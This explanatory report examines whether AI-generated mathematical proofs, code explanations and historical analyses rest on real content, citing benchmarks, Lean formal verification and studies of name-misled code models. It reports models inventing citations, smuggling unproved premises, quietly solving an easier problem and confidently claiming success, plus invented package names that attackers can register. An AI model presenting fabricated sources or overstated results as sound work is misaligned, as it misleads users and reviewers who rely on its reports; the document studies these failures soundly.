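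Every submission from Humanize, the only system built on an open-weight model, contained major errors. First Proof (2026) reports that reviewers found it generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, the leading model of December 2025. But at least one system solved each of the ten problems.

The exposition and citations were weaker than the mathematics. Reviewers judged the citations adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's. ProofCouncil earned full marks for exposition on four solutions, but about a third of its solutions had negative average exposition scores. In *Proof or Bluff?*, models confidently claimed success despite weak mathematics. By October, the best systems often produced correct arguments that mathematicians found hard to read. One of the referees had already said in June that a flawless solution to problem 6 had the main ideas of the human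 proof with the "conceptual underpinnings stripped out".

The figures 2, 7 and 9 out of 10 measure different things, so they don't form a single rising trend. February's 2 comes from the organisers' informal tests of two models. June's 7 counts the problems that at least one of four systems solved, and the matching figure for October is 10. October's 9 is the score of one system. The problems, models and standard for passing also changed each time, and in October a system had a reason to hold back a doubtful proof. Jiang and colleagues conclude that nobody should combine the June and October rounds into one success rate.

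Even comparing a single system across rounds takes care. First Proof states that ProofCouncil solved two more problems in October than in June, which does not seem to match its official June score of 6. The mismatch is probably due to problem 6, which ProofCouncil never answered because of errors in OpenAI's service. The organisers thought it would plausibly have solved that problem because its main model, GPT-5.5 Pro, did. *ProofCouncil* (2026) leaves the problem out. On the other nine, the system solved six, while a single query to GPT-5.5 Pro solved four.

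The extra accuracy is expensive. ProofCouncil's October run cost $1,888, compared with $36 for GPT-6 Astra alone. A harness also doesn't guarantee an improvement, since MerLean used GPT-6 Astra too and solved fewer problems than that model did alone with one query per problem.

### A false premise with correct deductions

Question 1 in February's set shows how a proof can be wrong even though almost every step is right. It came from the mathematician Martin Hairer and concerns Φ⁴₃, a random field from quantum physics. A random field is roughly a random value at every point of a space, which here is three-dimensional. Let μ be the field's probability distribution, and let μ_ψ be the shifted distribution produced by adding a smooth function ψ, nonzero somewhere, to every possible outcome of the field. Hairer asked whether μ and μ_ψ are equivalent, meaning that the same events have probability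 zero under both.

Coin flips show how two distributions can fail to be equivalent. Suppose a fair coin lands heads 50% of the time and a biased coin 60%. Over ten flips, either coin can produce any sequence, so the two distributions are equivalent. Over infinitely many flips, the share of heads is 50% for the fair coin and 60% for the biased one, each with probability 1, so the sequence identifies the coin with certainty. Mathematicians call such distributions mutually singular. Two distributions over random fields can also be mutually singular, because a random field has infinitely many levels of fine detail.

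Hairer and Jacopo Peroni proved that μ and μ_ψ are mutually singular. They used a quantity calculated from the field at finer and finer resolution. For the original field, this quantity shrinks to zero. The shift adds a term that grows as the resolution becomes finer, so the quantity no longer shrinks to zero.

In some of the organisers' tests, the model reached the opposite answer. In essence, its argument was

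μ ~ ν ~ ν_ψ ~ μ_ψ

where ~ means "is equivalent to", ν is the distribution of the free field (the matching field without interactions), and ν_ψ is its shifted version. A well-known theorem says that the free field is equivalent to its own smooth shifts, so ν ~ ν_ψ is correct. If μ ~ ν is true, then μ_ψ ~ ν_ψ is true as well, because adding the same function to both fields preserves equivalence. The conclusion follows, but the premise μ ~ ν is false. It holds for the two-dimensional version of the field and fails for the three-dimensional one.

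*Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (Banerjee and Bhattacharjee, 2026) reports the same false premise from an older and weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The model's answer describes the equivalence as "a fundamental result in constructive field theory" and gives no proof or source. A reader who checks only whether each line follows from the one before will find no mistake. The premise also looks like ordinary background, since it would be true of a field with one dimension fewer. In the terms used earlier, it is a wrong filling in a well-formed statement, and the whole answer depends on it.

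GPT-5.2 Pro also gave a different answer to this question. It quoted a note on Hairer's homepage and claimed that the note contained a detailed proof. The note has only a very short sketch of one.

### Four types of failure

Banerjee and Bhattacharjee used the organisers' comments on the February answers to identify four types of failure. They call the one in Hairer's question "premise smuggling". The table uses plainer names.

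| Type | What goes wrong | February example |
|---|---|---|
| Invented citation | The model makes up a paper or lemma, or credits a source with a result it doesn't contain. | On question 5, some answers cited lemmas that do not exist, and one cited an entire invented paper. |
| Unsupported premise | The argument depends on a claim that the model states as known, without proof or source. | On question 1, the model assumed that μ and ν are equivalent. |
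| Changed problem | The model solves an easier or different problem and presents the result as an answer to the original. | Question 3 asked for a random process with certain long-run probabilities and ruled out using their formula to build it. The model used a general recipe that needs the formula. |
| Steps that don't fit together | Each local step works, but the model never shows that the steps are compatible. | On question 8, the model smoothed a surface near its corners. In one answer, this changed the shape near the edges, so the next step no longer applied. |

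A proof can fail in more than one of these ways. GPT-5.5 Pro's answer to problem 4 in June used an invented citation to support the claim it was supposed to prove. Anyone who opened Guth's paper could have caught that error. An unsupported premise is harder to catch because it has no citation to check.

Banerjee and Bhattacharjee checked how often the first two types occur in eight proofs that Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote for questions 1, 2 and 5. None of the proofs was correct. A program extracted 22 citations and matched 16 to papers in an online archive. Its check of the other six was inconclusive, and the researchers did not confirm that any citation was invented. But every proof depended on at least one unsupported premise.

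They also built a detector that looked for phrases such as "fundamental result", "well-known" and "standard argument", then asked a model whether each flagged claim really lacked support. All five claims it confirmed were indeed unsupported, but they came from only four of the eight proofs. The other four proofs used no such phrases. They applied a real theorem or rule where its conditions weren't met. One proof used a formula as if a "twist" in the problem made no difference, although the question was mainly about that twist. Finding such errors requires checking a theorem's conditions against the problem, which a search for suspicious wording doesn't do.

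This audit is very small. One person read the proofs for unsupported premises, and the three questions came from cases where the organisers had already reported invented citations or false premises. The citation matching was also lenient, and in one case it paired a number theory reference with a paper on gravitational waves because the authors shared a surname. We cannot use these results to estimate how often any model makes these errors, especially a model from late 2026. But they show that a proof can cite real papers throughout and still rest on a claim that nobody has proved. This type of failure is not limited to one weak model, since the June referees found similar gaps in the work of much stronger systems.

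### The open problems that AI proved

In the same year, AI systems proved results that mathematicians had been unable to prove for decades. OpenAI solved the unit distance problem in May, and on 8 September it published a 166-page resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns whether the equations of fluid motion always have smooth solutions. Jiang and colleagues explain in their survey that the proof constructs a flow that starts from rest, is driven by a smooth force, and has a velocity that grows without limit in finite time. About 10,000 agents worked on the problem for 88 hours, and writing and checking a formal version took another 17 hours.

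On 6 October, OpenAI released a collection of several hundred manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. One family proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. Another shows that a set of functions, including the Riemann zeta function, has no zeros with real part greater than 7/8. These proofs have content, because a system that could only reproduce the look of a proof would not settle hundreds of questions that had no published answer to copy.

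OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems for the October collection and chose what to publish, so the collection shows what a model can prove but could leave out thousands of convincing failures. The organisers of First Proof graded everything that a system submitted, which makes it a better guide to how far someone can trust the next proof that a model writes.

On 7 October, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts in algebraic geometry because a sign error had invalidated a construction they all needed. According to the blog thezvi, they came from a group without formal proofs in the language Lean. Three withdrawals is a low rate so far for a collection of this size, but mathematicians have had little time to read the rest.

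### What a formal check guarantees

Lean is a proof assistant, a program that checks proofs written in a precise formal language. A person or a model writes both the theorem and its proof in that language. A small core program called the kernel accepts the proof only if every step follows by fixed rules from axioms, definitions and theorems that it has already checked. It rejects "by standard arguments" as a step, and a citation works only if Lean's library contains the cited theorem with its own checked proof. An author who wanted to use the false premise from Hairer's question would have to prove it, which is impossible, or openly add it as an assumption.

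Lean lets authors mark an unfinished step with the word "sorry" and accepts the step for now. The survey by Jiang and colleagues describes audits in which weak checks, such as compiling the file and searching its text, let through proofs with hidden assumptions of this kind. A proper check therefore also lists every axiom the finished proof depends on.

Formal proofs used to take experts years to write, but AI has made writing them much faster. According to the same survey, a team of Claude agents formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days with occasional human direction. Mathematicians had already proved the theorem, so the agents' task was to write out the proof formally, with no gaps.

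If the kernel accepts a proof and its axioms are acceptable, the formal statement is true, barring a bug in the software. This rules out three of the four types of failure: unsupported premises, invented citations used in place of an argument, and steps that don't fit together. The fourth, a changed problem, is still possible because the kernel cannot check whether the formal statement means the same as the written one.

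Suppose someone tries to formalise Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, but mistakenly requires the number to be both greater than 2 and less than 2. No number meets this condition, so the statement has no possible counterexample, and Lean will accept a proof of a line or two. The file compiles and may have "Goldbach" in its title, but it proves nothing about primes.

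Mistakes like this occur in practice. An audit of five collections of Lean problems, which the survey also covers, used machine checks to confirm 398 faults, including false statements and theorems that were true only because nothing could satisfy their conditions. A translation can also go wrong less obviously, by leaving out a case, adding an assumption or weakening the conclusion. In *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a platform that looks for such changes before anyone starts on the proof, then locks the statement so that a model can't change it to make the proof easier. They warn that this check may be unavailable even when the formal proof succeeds.

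A formal proof may also cover only part of a manuscript. In OpenAI's October collection, the Lean files for the family of manuscripts on Mahler's conjecture cover selected bounds on the volumes of geometric shapes, but not the related inequalities about functions. A reader who sees that the family has a Lean proof could easily assume that the proof covers everything in it.

Lean still leaves the reader much less to check. Without a formal proof, an expert who wants to be sure of the Navier–Stokes result has to check 166 pages, any of which could contain a false premise. With one, the expert needs to check only the formal statement and the definitions it uses, such as what counts as a smooth force or a solution of the equations. That takes expertise, but Lean checks the kind of difficult steps that June's solutions tended to pass over.

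## Do explanations of code describe what the code does?

Code is easier to check than a proof because anyone can run it. It also lets researchers separate form from content. Programmers choose most of the names in a program, and renaming a variable everywhere it appears doesn't change what the program does. Researchers can therefore change either a program's wording or its behaviour while keeping the other the same, and see whether a model's explanation changes.

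Here is an example in the programming language Python:

```python
def sort_scores(scores):
    result = []
    for s in scores:
        result.insert(0, s)
    return result
```

An explanation based on the name might describe the function as sorting scores from lowest to highest by inserting each one into its correct position in a new list. This is how insertion sort works, but this function never compares two scores. Its fourth line puts each score at the front of the new list, which reverses the order, so 70, 90, 80 becomes 80, 90, 70. An explanation based on the logic would describe this reversal and ideally add that the name is misleading. It would still be true if you renamed the function `f`, while the explanation based on the name would lose most of its support.

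In December 2022, within days of ChatGPT's release, the programming site Stack Overflow temporarily banned answers written with it because too many looked good but were wrong. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (2024), Samia Kabir and colleagues examined ChatGPT's answers to 517 Stack Overflow questions and found incorrect information in 52% of them. Participants in a small user study overlooked the incorrect information 39% of the time. That version of ChatGPT is now obsolete, and the figures don't show whether names had misled it.

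### Removing names and replacing them

Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) used a method they call Face/Off to test how much models depend on names. It renames the functions, parameters and variables defined in a piece of code but leaves the operations, numbers and order of execution unchanged. Each program had four versions: one with the original names, one with names of similar meaning, one with placeholders such as `func0` and `var0`, and one with misleading names from an unrelated program.

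The models had to match code with descriptions, search for code, summarise it in a sentence, and complete half-written functions. The researchers tested GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3 70B and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 on all the tasks except search, for which they used smaller specialised models. Scores generally fell as the names became less informative, and were always lowest when the names were misleading. For example, OpenAI's text-embedding-3 scored 91 out of 100 at code search with the original names, 72 with placeholders and 47 with misleading names.

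A lower score could mean only that strange names confuse a model. To test whether models follow misleading names, Shen and colleagues had them choose between a description of what the code did and a description of the program that the misleading names came from. The table shows how often models chose correctly and their results on completing functions. Each cell gives the scores for original names, placeholders and misleading names.

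| Model | Right description chosen | Function completed correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 93% / 81% / 52% | 67% / 65% / 56% |
| Llama 3 70B | 99% / 99% / 73% | 62% / 58% / 41% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 99% / 99% / 79% | 86% / 89% / 57% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 99% / 99% / 76% | 88% / 84% / 73% |

When the names were misleading, the models chose the description that matched the names between 21% and 48% of the time. Three of the four models did about as well with placeholders as with the original names, so they could identify the right description from the logic alone, but misleading names still sometimes led them to the wrong one. A familiar sentence pattern had a similar effect in the experiments by Shaib and colleagues described earlier.

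One function that GPT-3.5-turbo had to complete calculated the mean absolute deviation, the average distance of a set of numbers from their mean. The model completed it correctly with the original names and with placeholders. When the function was named `even_odd_count`, the model wrote code that counted the even and odd numbers and returned the difference, although the line it was given calculated a mean.

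Shen and colleagues warned the models that the names might have been altered and asked them to replace the names with placeholders before summarising the code. This improved several scores, but no model did as well as it had with the original names. Fine-tuning smaller models on code with placeholder names also reduced the damage from misleading names, but it made their summaries of ordinary code worse.

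The effect was much smaller when the answer was obvious from the surrounding code. In another test, models had to identify a variable's type, such as text or a whole number, in 317 such cases. Renaming the variable changed accuracy by at most about three percentage points, and sometimes improved it.

### When is it reasonable to trust a name?

Shen and colleagues do not treat the use of names as an error. Names in ordinary code usually describe what the code does, so a reader who ignored them would lose good evidence. The problem is giving a name too much weight when the code contradicts it.

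Names in a program can carry information that its logic doesn't. *When Names Disappear* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a Minesweeper program, which GPT-4o identified as the game when the original names were present. Without them, GPT-4o described the updates to a grid line by line and never mentioned a game. Across a collection of similar programs, its summaries scored 87.3 out of 100 with the original names and 58.7 without them, while DeepSeek V3's fell from 87.7 to 76.7. GPT-4o's score fell only from 73.4 to 70.1 on solutions to programming contests, where variable names are typically a letter or two long and the algorithm often reveals the purpose.

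The evidence may therefore support only a vague summary of the renamed Minesweeper program. Calling `sort_scores` a sorting function is a different failure, because the code shows that it isn't one.

Names can also trigger a memorised answer. Le and colleagues asked models to predict the output of existing programs on new inputs. On the contest programs, GPT-4o gave the output for the old input in 13 cases. This fell to five when the names were hard to tell apart and two when they were misleading. *ALIAS* (2026) found a possible sign of memorisation in a much newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, which had to write formal specifications of how systems behave. It scored 30.1% with the original names, 19.7% with random names and 20.0% with new, meaningful names. If the model had only needed readable names, it should have scored higher with the meaningful names than with the random ones. However, the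 grading depended on the names in the answer, which may explain part of the fall.

People also use names to understand code. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (Le, Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) compared small models with 50 computer science students who had predicted the output of short programs in an earlier study. Beginners' accuracy fell from 34% with the original names to 26% with misleading ones, while the most experienced students' accuracy rose from 40% to 56%. The groups were small, so that rise may be due to chance. A 7-billion-parameter reasoning model fell from 64% to 52%, closer to the beginners' pattern. *CodeCrash* (Lam, 2025) tested 17 models on predicting inputs and outputs, and found that altering the natural-language text in code reduced accuracy by more than 11 percentage points.

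### Do newer models still follow the name?

All the models in the Face/Off study date from 2024 or earlier. Khatib, Vasilescu and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-4 with the newer GPT-5.2 in *Using Mutation-Analysis to Examine an LLM's Ability to Summarize Code*. They asked both models to explain 50 short Python programs in plain English. They then made three small changes to each program, altering what it did but leaving most of its wording alone, and asked for new explanations. A person checked whether the two explanations revealed the change.

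GPT-4's explanations revealed 49.3% of the 150 changes, and GPT-5.2's revealed 85.3%. In a separate set of programs, the researchers changed a function called `get_min` to return the last item in a list instead of the first, but GPT-4 still wrote that it returned the smallest. When they deleted a line that moved an index forward in a standard sorting method, GPT-4 still described the index moving. Other explanations were true but too general to reveal the change, so a missed change doesn't always mean a false explanation.

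In nearly half of the cases where GPT-5.2 detected the change, it also described the code as incorrect, for instance by predicting that it would crash. Khatib and colleagues suggest that the model may be detecting departures from familiar algorithms without reasoning deeply about the code. But detecting a departure still requires reading what the code does, which GPT-4 often failed to do. The programs were mostly single functions, where the task is easiest. On the separate set, GPT-4's success rate fell from 76.5% for single functions to 17.3% for larger programs that run several tasks at once, and the researchers did not test GPT-5.2 on those larger programs.

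The problem also occurs with code that nobody has altered to mislead a model. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, searched a collection made up mostly of real chatbot conversations for unexpected answers, then edited the prompts to find the causes. In one case, a user wanted an explanation of an animation script that included this function:

```javascript
function randomNum(max, min) {
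  return Math.floor(Math.random() * max) + min;
}
```

`Math.random()` gives a random fraction from 0 up to but not including 1. For `randomNum(10, 2)`, the code multiplies this by 10, rounds down to a whole number from 0 to 9, and adds 2, so the result is between 2 and 11. Google's Gemma-3-27B gave the range as 2 to 9. It got the range wrong in 26 of 30 answers, but only once in 30 after the researchers renamed `max` and `min` to `a` and `b`. The programmer may well have intended `max` as an upper limit, in which case the model described the intended behaviour and missed the bug. This case doesn't show how common the error is, because the researchers were looking for odd behaviour and the model answered without a reasoning trace.

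A model can also describe code correctly and still use the wrong name. Guzmán Lorenzo (2026), in *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation*, tested Claude Opus 4.6 on code with false names, such as "attraction" for a force that pushes objects apart. The model corrected the false names whenever the code was readable. When he scrambled the code and asked the model to restore it, the model kept false names, even when told to check each name against the mathematics. Yet in 15 of 17 such runs on one program, its comments described the operation correctly. When he asked for a new implementation instead, the false names mostly disappeared. The study covers only two programs, and a model asked to restore code may reasonably keep the names it finds, but the results show that a wrong name in the output doesn't prove that the model misread the code.

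### What if a plus sign means minus?

Programmers choose variable names, but a symbol such as `+` means much the same thing in almost every programming language. In *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*, Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could set such a meaning aside. They gave models the complete rules of a small programming language and asked whether a program would run or break a rule and, if it broke one, which. For each of 491 valid programs, they made five faulty versions, each with a different error, such as dividing by zero or using an undeclared variable.

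They then changed the language in two ways. In the swapped version, familiar symbols exchanged meanings, so `+` meant subtraction and `*` meant division. In the other, unfamiliar symbols replaced the usual ones, such as a star in place of `+`. The prompt included the new rules in both cases. The table gives the accuracy of the three strongest models under one of the two ways of writing the rules. Each cell gives the results for usual, swapped and unfamiliar symbols. Random guessing scored about 17%.

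| Model | Short programs written by people | Long programs generated by software |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Qwen 32B | 99% / 77% / 98% | 89% / 58% / 68% |
| Ministral 3 14B, with reasoning | 99% / 79% / 91% | 88% / 54% / 66% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, with reasoning | 99% / 81% / 72% | 73% / 48% / 24% |

The clearest result is DeepSeek-Qwen's on short programs. It followed the rules almost perfectly when the symbols were unfamiliar, so its fall to 77% with swapped symbols suggests that their usual meanings interfered. Much of that fall could come from missed divisions by zero, since `3045 * 0` is one under the swapped rules but looks harmless. Accuracy on division by zero did fall, and this error occurs in one program in six, so missing it every time would lower overall accuracy by about 17 percentage points.

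Marinov and colleagues conclude that models rely on what they learned in pretraining instead of applying the rules they are given, but this explains only part of their results. Across all the models and both ways of writing the rules, the median fall on short programs was 19 points with swapped symbols and 32 with unfamiliar ones. An unfamiliar symbol has no usual meaning to override, so many models must also have had trouble applying written rules at all. The study tested models with 3 to 32 billion parameters and did not include the leading commercial systems.

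### Packages that do not exist

Models often write code that depends on packages, ready-made code that other programmers publish in online registries. The main registries are PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. A model can invent a package name just as it can invent a reference, for example after `pip install`, the usual command for installing a Python package.

Spracklen and colleagues published the best-known measurement of this problem at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. They generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models and found 205,474 different invented names. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same prompts to five newer models. He published results in May, then rechecked the names against the live registries in November. The table uses the November figures.

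| Models | Share of package mentions that were invented |
|---|---|
| Commercial models in the original study, average | 5.2% |
| Open models in the original study, average | 21.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.0% |

The best model in the original study, GPT-4 Turbo, also had a rate of 3.6%, so the leading commercial models had barely improved on this measure. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model in the new test, did much better than the earlier open models, but one large model's result is weak evidence about the smaller ones that many people run.

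These rates depend on how researchers count invented packages. Python programmers install a package called PyYAML but write `import yaml` to use it, so a simple check could count `yaml` as invented. Correcting this kind of mistake and others lowered Churilov's rates by about a fifth. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (Djire, Barr and colleagues, 2026) found that wrongly counting Python's built-in modules could raise the rate by up to 9.4 percentage points, though this error did not affect Churilov's figures. The original study did not use Churilov's corrected method, so the small difference between the older and newer commercial models may not be a real improvement.

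Djire and colleagues note, citing the original study, that a model often repeats an invented package name when it answers again. Different models shared invented names less often in that study, where 81% of the distinct names were invented by only one model. But Churilov found 104 names that all five newer models invented. These make up under 5% of the distinct names in his data but account for about 42% of the times a model wrote an invented name. More than half of the 104 differ from a real package's name by a single character. One likely cause of the overlap is that the models learn from similar tutorials, which refer to packages informally.

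An attacker can publish malicious code under a name that models often invent, then wait for someone to install it. Churilov found that about 1% of the invented names were registered within roughly six months, at least one of them with malware.

Package names are easier to check than most facts because each registry has a complete list. In *PackMonitor*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used such a list during generation. When a model began a package name in an install command, their program blocked every token that could not lead to a listed name. This reduced invented names to zero in all five models they tested. Putting information about real packages in the prompt is less reliable. Djire and colleagues tried it with 32 combinations of small model and programming language, and it lowered the rate of invented names in only 18. Restricting a model to listed names still doesn't ensure that it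 picks the right package for the job.

### What running the code can settle

In 2022, a chatbot typically wrote some code and left the user to find out whether it worked. Coding agents can now run the code and its tests, read error messages and make corrections before they reply. An invented package usually causes an error when the agent first tries to install it. Models couldn't check their work this way in the Face/Off study or Churilov's test, so the error rates from those studies don't tell us how often an agent's finished code is wrong.

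Code can pass its tests even if the explanation is wrong, because the tests run only the code. To check a claim in the explanation, an agent has to turn it into something it can run. For Gemma's claim about `randomNum(10, 2)`, it could call the function a few hundred times and would almost certainly see 10 and 11. For the claim that `sort_scores` sorts its input, it could try 70, 90, 80 and see that the result is out of order. It needs to choose the input carefully, because given 90, 80, 70, the function returns 70, 80, 90, which matches the false explanation.

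## Do AI-written historical analyses rest on real evidence?

Historians can't test claims about the past the way a coding agent tests a claim about a function by calling it, or the way Lean checks a proof step by step. Although a program can look up the year of a battle, it can't work out how much the battle mattered.

One essay topic in Poland's school-leaving examination claims that wars with Turkey contributed the most to the country's decline in the 17th century. The form of a good answer is easy to describe: a thesis, some background, several causes and a qualified judgement. The content takes more work, because the writer needs dated events, such as the Cossack uprising of 1648, the Swedish invasion of 1655 and the war of 1672–1676, in which Poland lost territory to the Ottoman Empire. The writer also has to treat sources as evidence rather than as fact. A nobleman's memoir that blames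 the Turks is much better evidence of what he wanted readers to believe than of why Poland declined. Finally, the writer has to compare explanations. The uprising and the invasion had already done great damage by 1672, which counts against blaming the Turkish wars most.

### An examination about examinations

For about 1,300 years, Chinese governments chose officials through examinations called the *keju*. *Can LLMs Act as Historians?* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces ProHist-Bench, a benchmark on the history of these examinations. Historians wrote its 400 questions and reference answers from 125 books, papers and archival collections.

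| Type of question | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Term | 90 | Define *zhujuan*, a copy of a candidate's paper in red ink. |
| Facts | 150 | How did entry inspections under the Qing dynasty prevent cheating? |
| Reasoning | 120 | What have scholars said about the link between the examinations and social change from the Tang dynasty to the Song? |
| Policy essay | 40 | Write as a candidate in 1833, in the "eight-legged" format, on a saying about ancient and modern stupidity. |

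The historians also wrote a list of scoring criteria for each question, about 27 on average. For *zhujuan*, an answer earns three points for explaining that clerks copied the candidate's paper in red, and three more for explaining that this prevented favouritism by examiners. Harder skills earn more. A general evaluation is worth one point, a conclusion supported by evidence four, and an account of how different scholars' views relate five. An invented source costs five points, and converting a Chinese reign year to the wrong Western year costs three. (People make that mistake too. The paper's English version of one question dates the 46th year of the Qianlong reign to 1749, but it was 1781.)

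The final score is the points earned minus penalties, as a percentage of the points available, and cannot fall below zero. The language model DeepSeek-R1 marked the answers. In a trial on 50 answers, its marks had an average correlation of 0.77 with historians' marks, which is good enough for comparing models but not for trusting individual marks.

On the first three types of question, the best of 18 models scored 28 out of 100, and half scored below 15. Gao and colleagues also used BERTScore to measure how closely each answer resembled the historians' answer. BERTScore compares the vectors that another language model assigns to the words in each text.

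| Model | Resemblance to historians' answers | Score on historians' criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 72.7 | 2.7 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 71.6 | 14.1 |
| Qwen3-Max | 75.0 | 17.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.0 | 26.7 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 72.5 | 28.1 |

Llama's answers were slightly closer to the historians' than Qwen3-235B's were on BERTScore, a measure of general resemblance, but they earned a tenth of the marks. BERTScores tend to fall in a narrow range, so small differences mean little, but the measure was still almost useless for telling which answers contained the right facts.

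Qwen3-Max scored 87 on the policy essays, compared with 18 on the other questions. The essay criteria mostly concern form, such as whether the four opening parts are present and whether the style suits the dynasty. Nearly all the models met at least 86% of the criteria for structure. But following some of the rules on form requires factual knowledge. A real candidate could be disqualified for writing a character from an emperor's name, so an essay that does this loses 60 points. Qwen3-235B, the best model on the other questions, got zero on one essay for breaking the rules on taboo characters or format.

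Gemini 3 Pro met all the criteria for essay structure, 47% of those for defining concepts, 27% of those for reasoning from evidence and 12% of those for relating scholars' views. No model exceeded 23% on scholars' views. On the question about the Tang and Song dynasties, for instance, an answer earns five points for mentioning the Japanese historian Naitō Konan's early 20th-century argument that the examinations changed fundamentally between the two dynasties. A model could accurately and fluently explain how the examinations weakened aristocratic families but miss those points because it named no historian.

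The models also did poorly on academic expression, meeting 45% of the criteria at best, which doesn't fit the idea that they have mastered the form of historical writing. But every percentage in that category is a multiple of one-eleventh, so the category probably has only 11 criteria.

Most lost marks came from omissions. Most models received few penalties, although a language model marking from a list may miss some invented sources. In the answers that Gao and colleagues examined closely, models often gave a correct general definition but left out details such as the names of punishments or the date when an official title changed. They also confused dynasties. For example, some treated the *huishi*, the standard name for the metropolitan examination under the Ming and Qing, as interchangeable with the *shengshi* of the Tang and Song.

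### Near-perfect scores on a school examination

Models do far better on questions written for students. In *Lost in Historical Time?*, Trzoss, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the 2023 to 2025 history exams from the *matura*, Poland's school-leaving examination. Students averaged 44%, while the models averaged between about 87% and 97%. Every model scored at or above the 94th percentile of students each year. The exams and official answers are online, so the models may have seen some of them in training.

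About 8% of the answers to short questions scored zero, and Trzoss and colleagues identified two recurring problems. One is taking a source's content at face value instead of asking who wrote it, when and why. A 2025 question gave extracts from three documents and asked which was written first. The models recognised the documents, but only Grok 4 and the two Gemini models answered correctly in all three attempts. GPT-5.4 was right once, and the other four models were always wrong.

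The researchers see the same problem in a 2024 question that gave two extracts from a chronicle and asked which described later events. Six of the eight models failed every time. The researchers say these models compared the contents of the extracts when they should have considered the author's context. That explanation is less convincing here, because a student would also have to compare the contents to work out the order of events.

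The second problem is that models often named relevant people or concepts but put them in the wrong period or order. One question that depended on chronology asked whether a source described the later history of a military force created by a certain treaty. Models had particular trouble with questions about communist Poland.

Seven of the eight models scored close to the maximum of 15 on the essays. Some topics, like the one about Turkey, contain a claim that Trzoss and colleagues expected a good essay to reject or qualify. GPT-5.4 supported such claims in six of nine essays. Across all the models, essays that took the wrong position averaged 14.68 points, compared with 14.69 for those that took the right one. The official marking scheme may deliberately allow students to defend any position, but if so, a near-perfect mark is poor evidence that a model has weighed competing explanations.

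### Records that archivists can't find

Footnotes let readers check a historian's evidence, but models can invent footnotes too. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which runs some of the world's most heavily used research archives, warned in its December 2025 *Important notice* that chatbots were inventing catalogue numbers, descriptions of documents and even online platforms. Vergano (2025), in *AI Slop Is Spurring Record Requests for Imaginary Journals*, names two of the inventions, the *Journal of International Relief* and the International Humanitarian Digital Repository.

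Suppose a user asks for evidence that relief workers reported food shortages in occupied Greece in 1943, and a model supplies this reference, which is invented here along with its archive:

> Letter from the delegate in Salonika to the Relief Division, 9 March 1943, Archives of the Northern Relief Society, NRS/C/14/27, folio 3.

A model could produce every part of it without having any information about such a letter.

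| Part of the reference | How a model could produce it |
|---|---|
| Salonika, 1943 | The question mentions Greece and the year, and Salonika is a large Greek city. |
| "Letter from the delegate in … to …" | Footnotes in histories of relief work often use this wording. |
| 9 March | Any day of the year would fit. |
| NRS/C/14/27 | Other references to the archive start with NRS/C, followed by two numbers. |
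| Folio 3 | A low page number suits almost any file. |

An archival reference is correct only if all its parts belong to the same document. If a model cites a letter in File 14/27, the file might well exist but contain invoices for blankets. A researcher who orders it will have to work out whether the model invented the letter, someone copied a number wrongly, or the archive moved the letter to another file.

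Invented records are harder to rule out than invented software packages, which a program can check against a complete registry. Published articles are also easier to check, because they normally appear in several library catalogues and databases. A letter may exist in only one copy, and archives often catalogue whole boxes or files without listing each document inside. Sarah Falls of the Library of Virginia told Vergano that her staff find it much harder to prove that a unique record doesn't exist. The ICRC also explained that a missing document does not mean it is withholding information.

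Kalai and colleagues' bound depends on facts that appear only once in the training data, so it fits archival references better than published ones. A particular letter may appear in only one historian's footnotes, or in no digital text at all, while the format of archival references appears in thousands of books.

Developers train many models to decline when a subject is unfamiliar, as described earlier, so the ICRC goes too far when it states that chatbots always produce an answer and cannot indicate that no information exists. But a model's reply that it doesn't know of a letter reflects only its own memory. Without access to the archive's catalogue, the model has no good basis for telling a user whether the archive holds the letter.

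Reliable counts are scarce. The Library of Virginia estimates that ChatGPT generated 15% of the reference questions it receives by email, but this is one library's figure, and only some of those questions include invented citations. According to heise online, other libraries had complained before the ICRC did. Library Learning Space (2026) published an interview with a Durham University librarian about the problem in May, but its introduction gives no newer count.

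### Are these ordinary gaps in knowledge?

Models might know less about places and periods that left fewer records, as we would expect from the way they learn rare facts. Some results support this. On ProHist-Bench, the best models scored above 30 on major dynasties such as the Tang, Song and Ming, but every model did worse on the Liao and Jin, which left fewer texts. In the Polish study, six of the eight models scored 2 to 11 percentage points lower on Polish history than on world history, while the two strongest showed almost no difference.

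Gao and colleagues had about 20 history professors and doctoral students answer ProHist-Bench questions. The historians averaged 29 from memory, slightly below Gemini 3 Pro's 34 in the same comparison, and 61 with access to reference works. A score of about 30 therefore doesn't show that a model is only imitating a historian, since historians score about the same without reference works.

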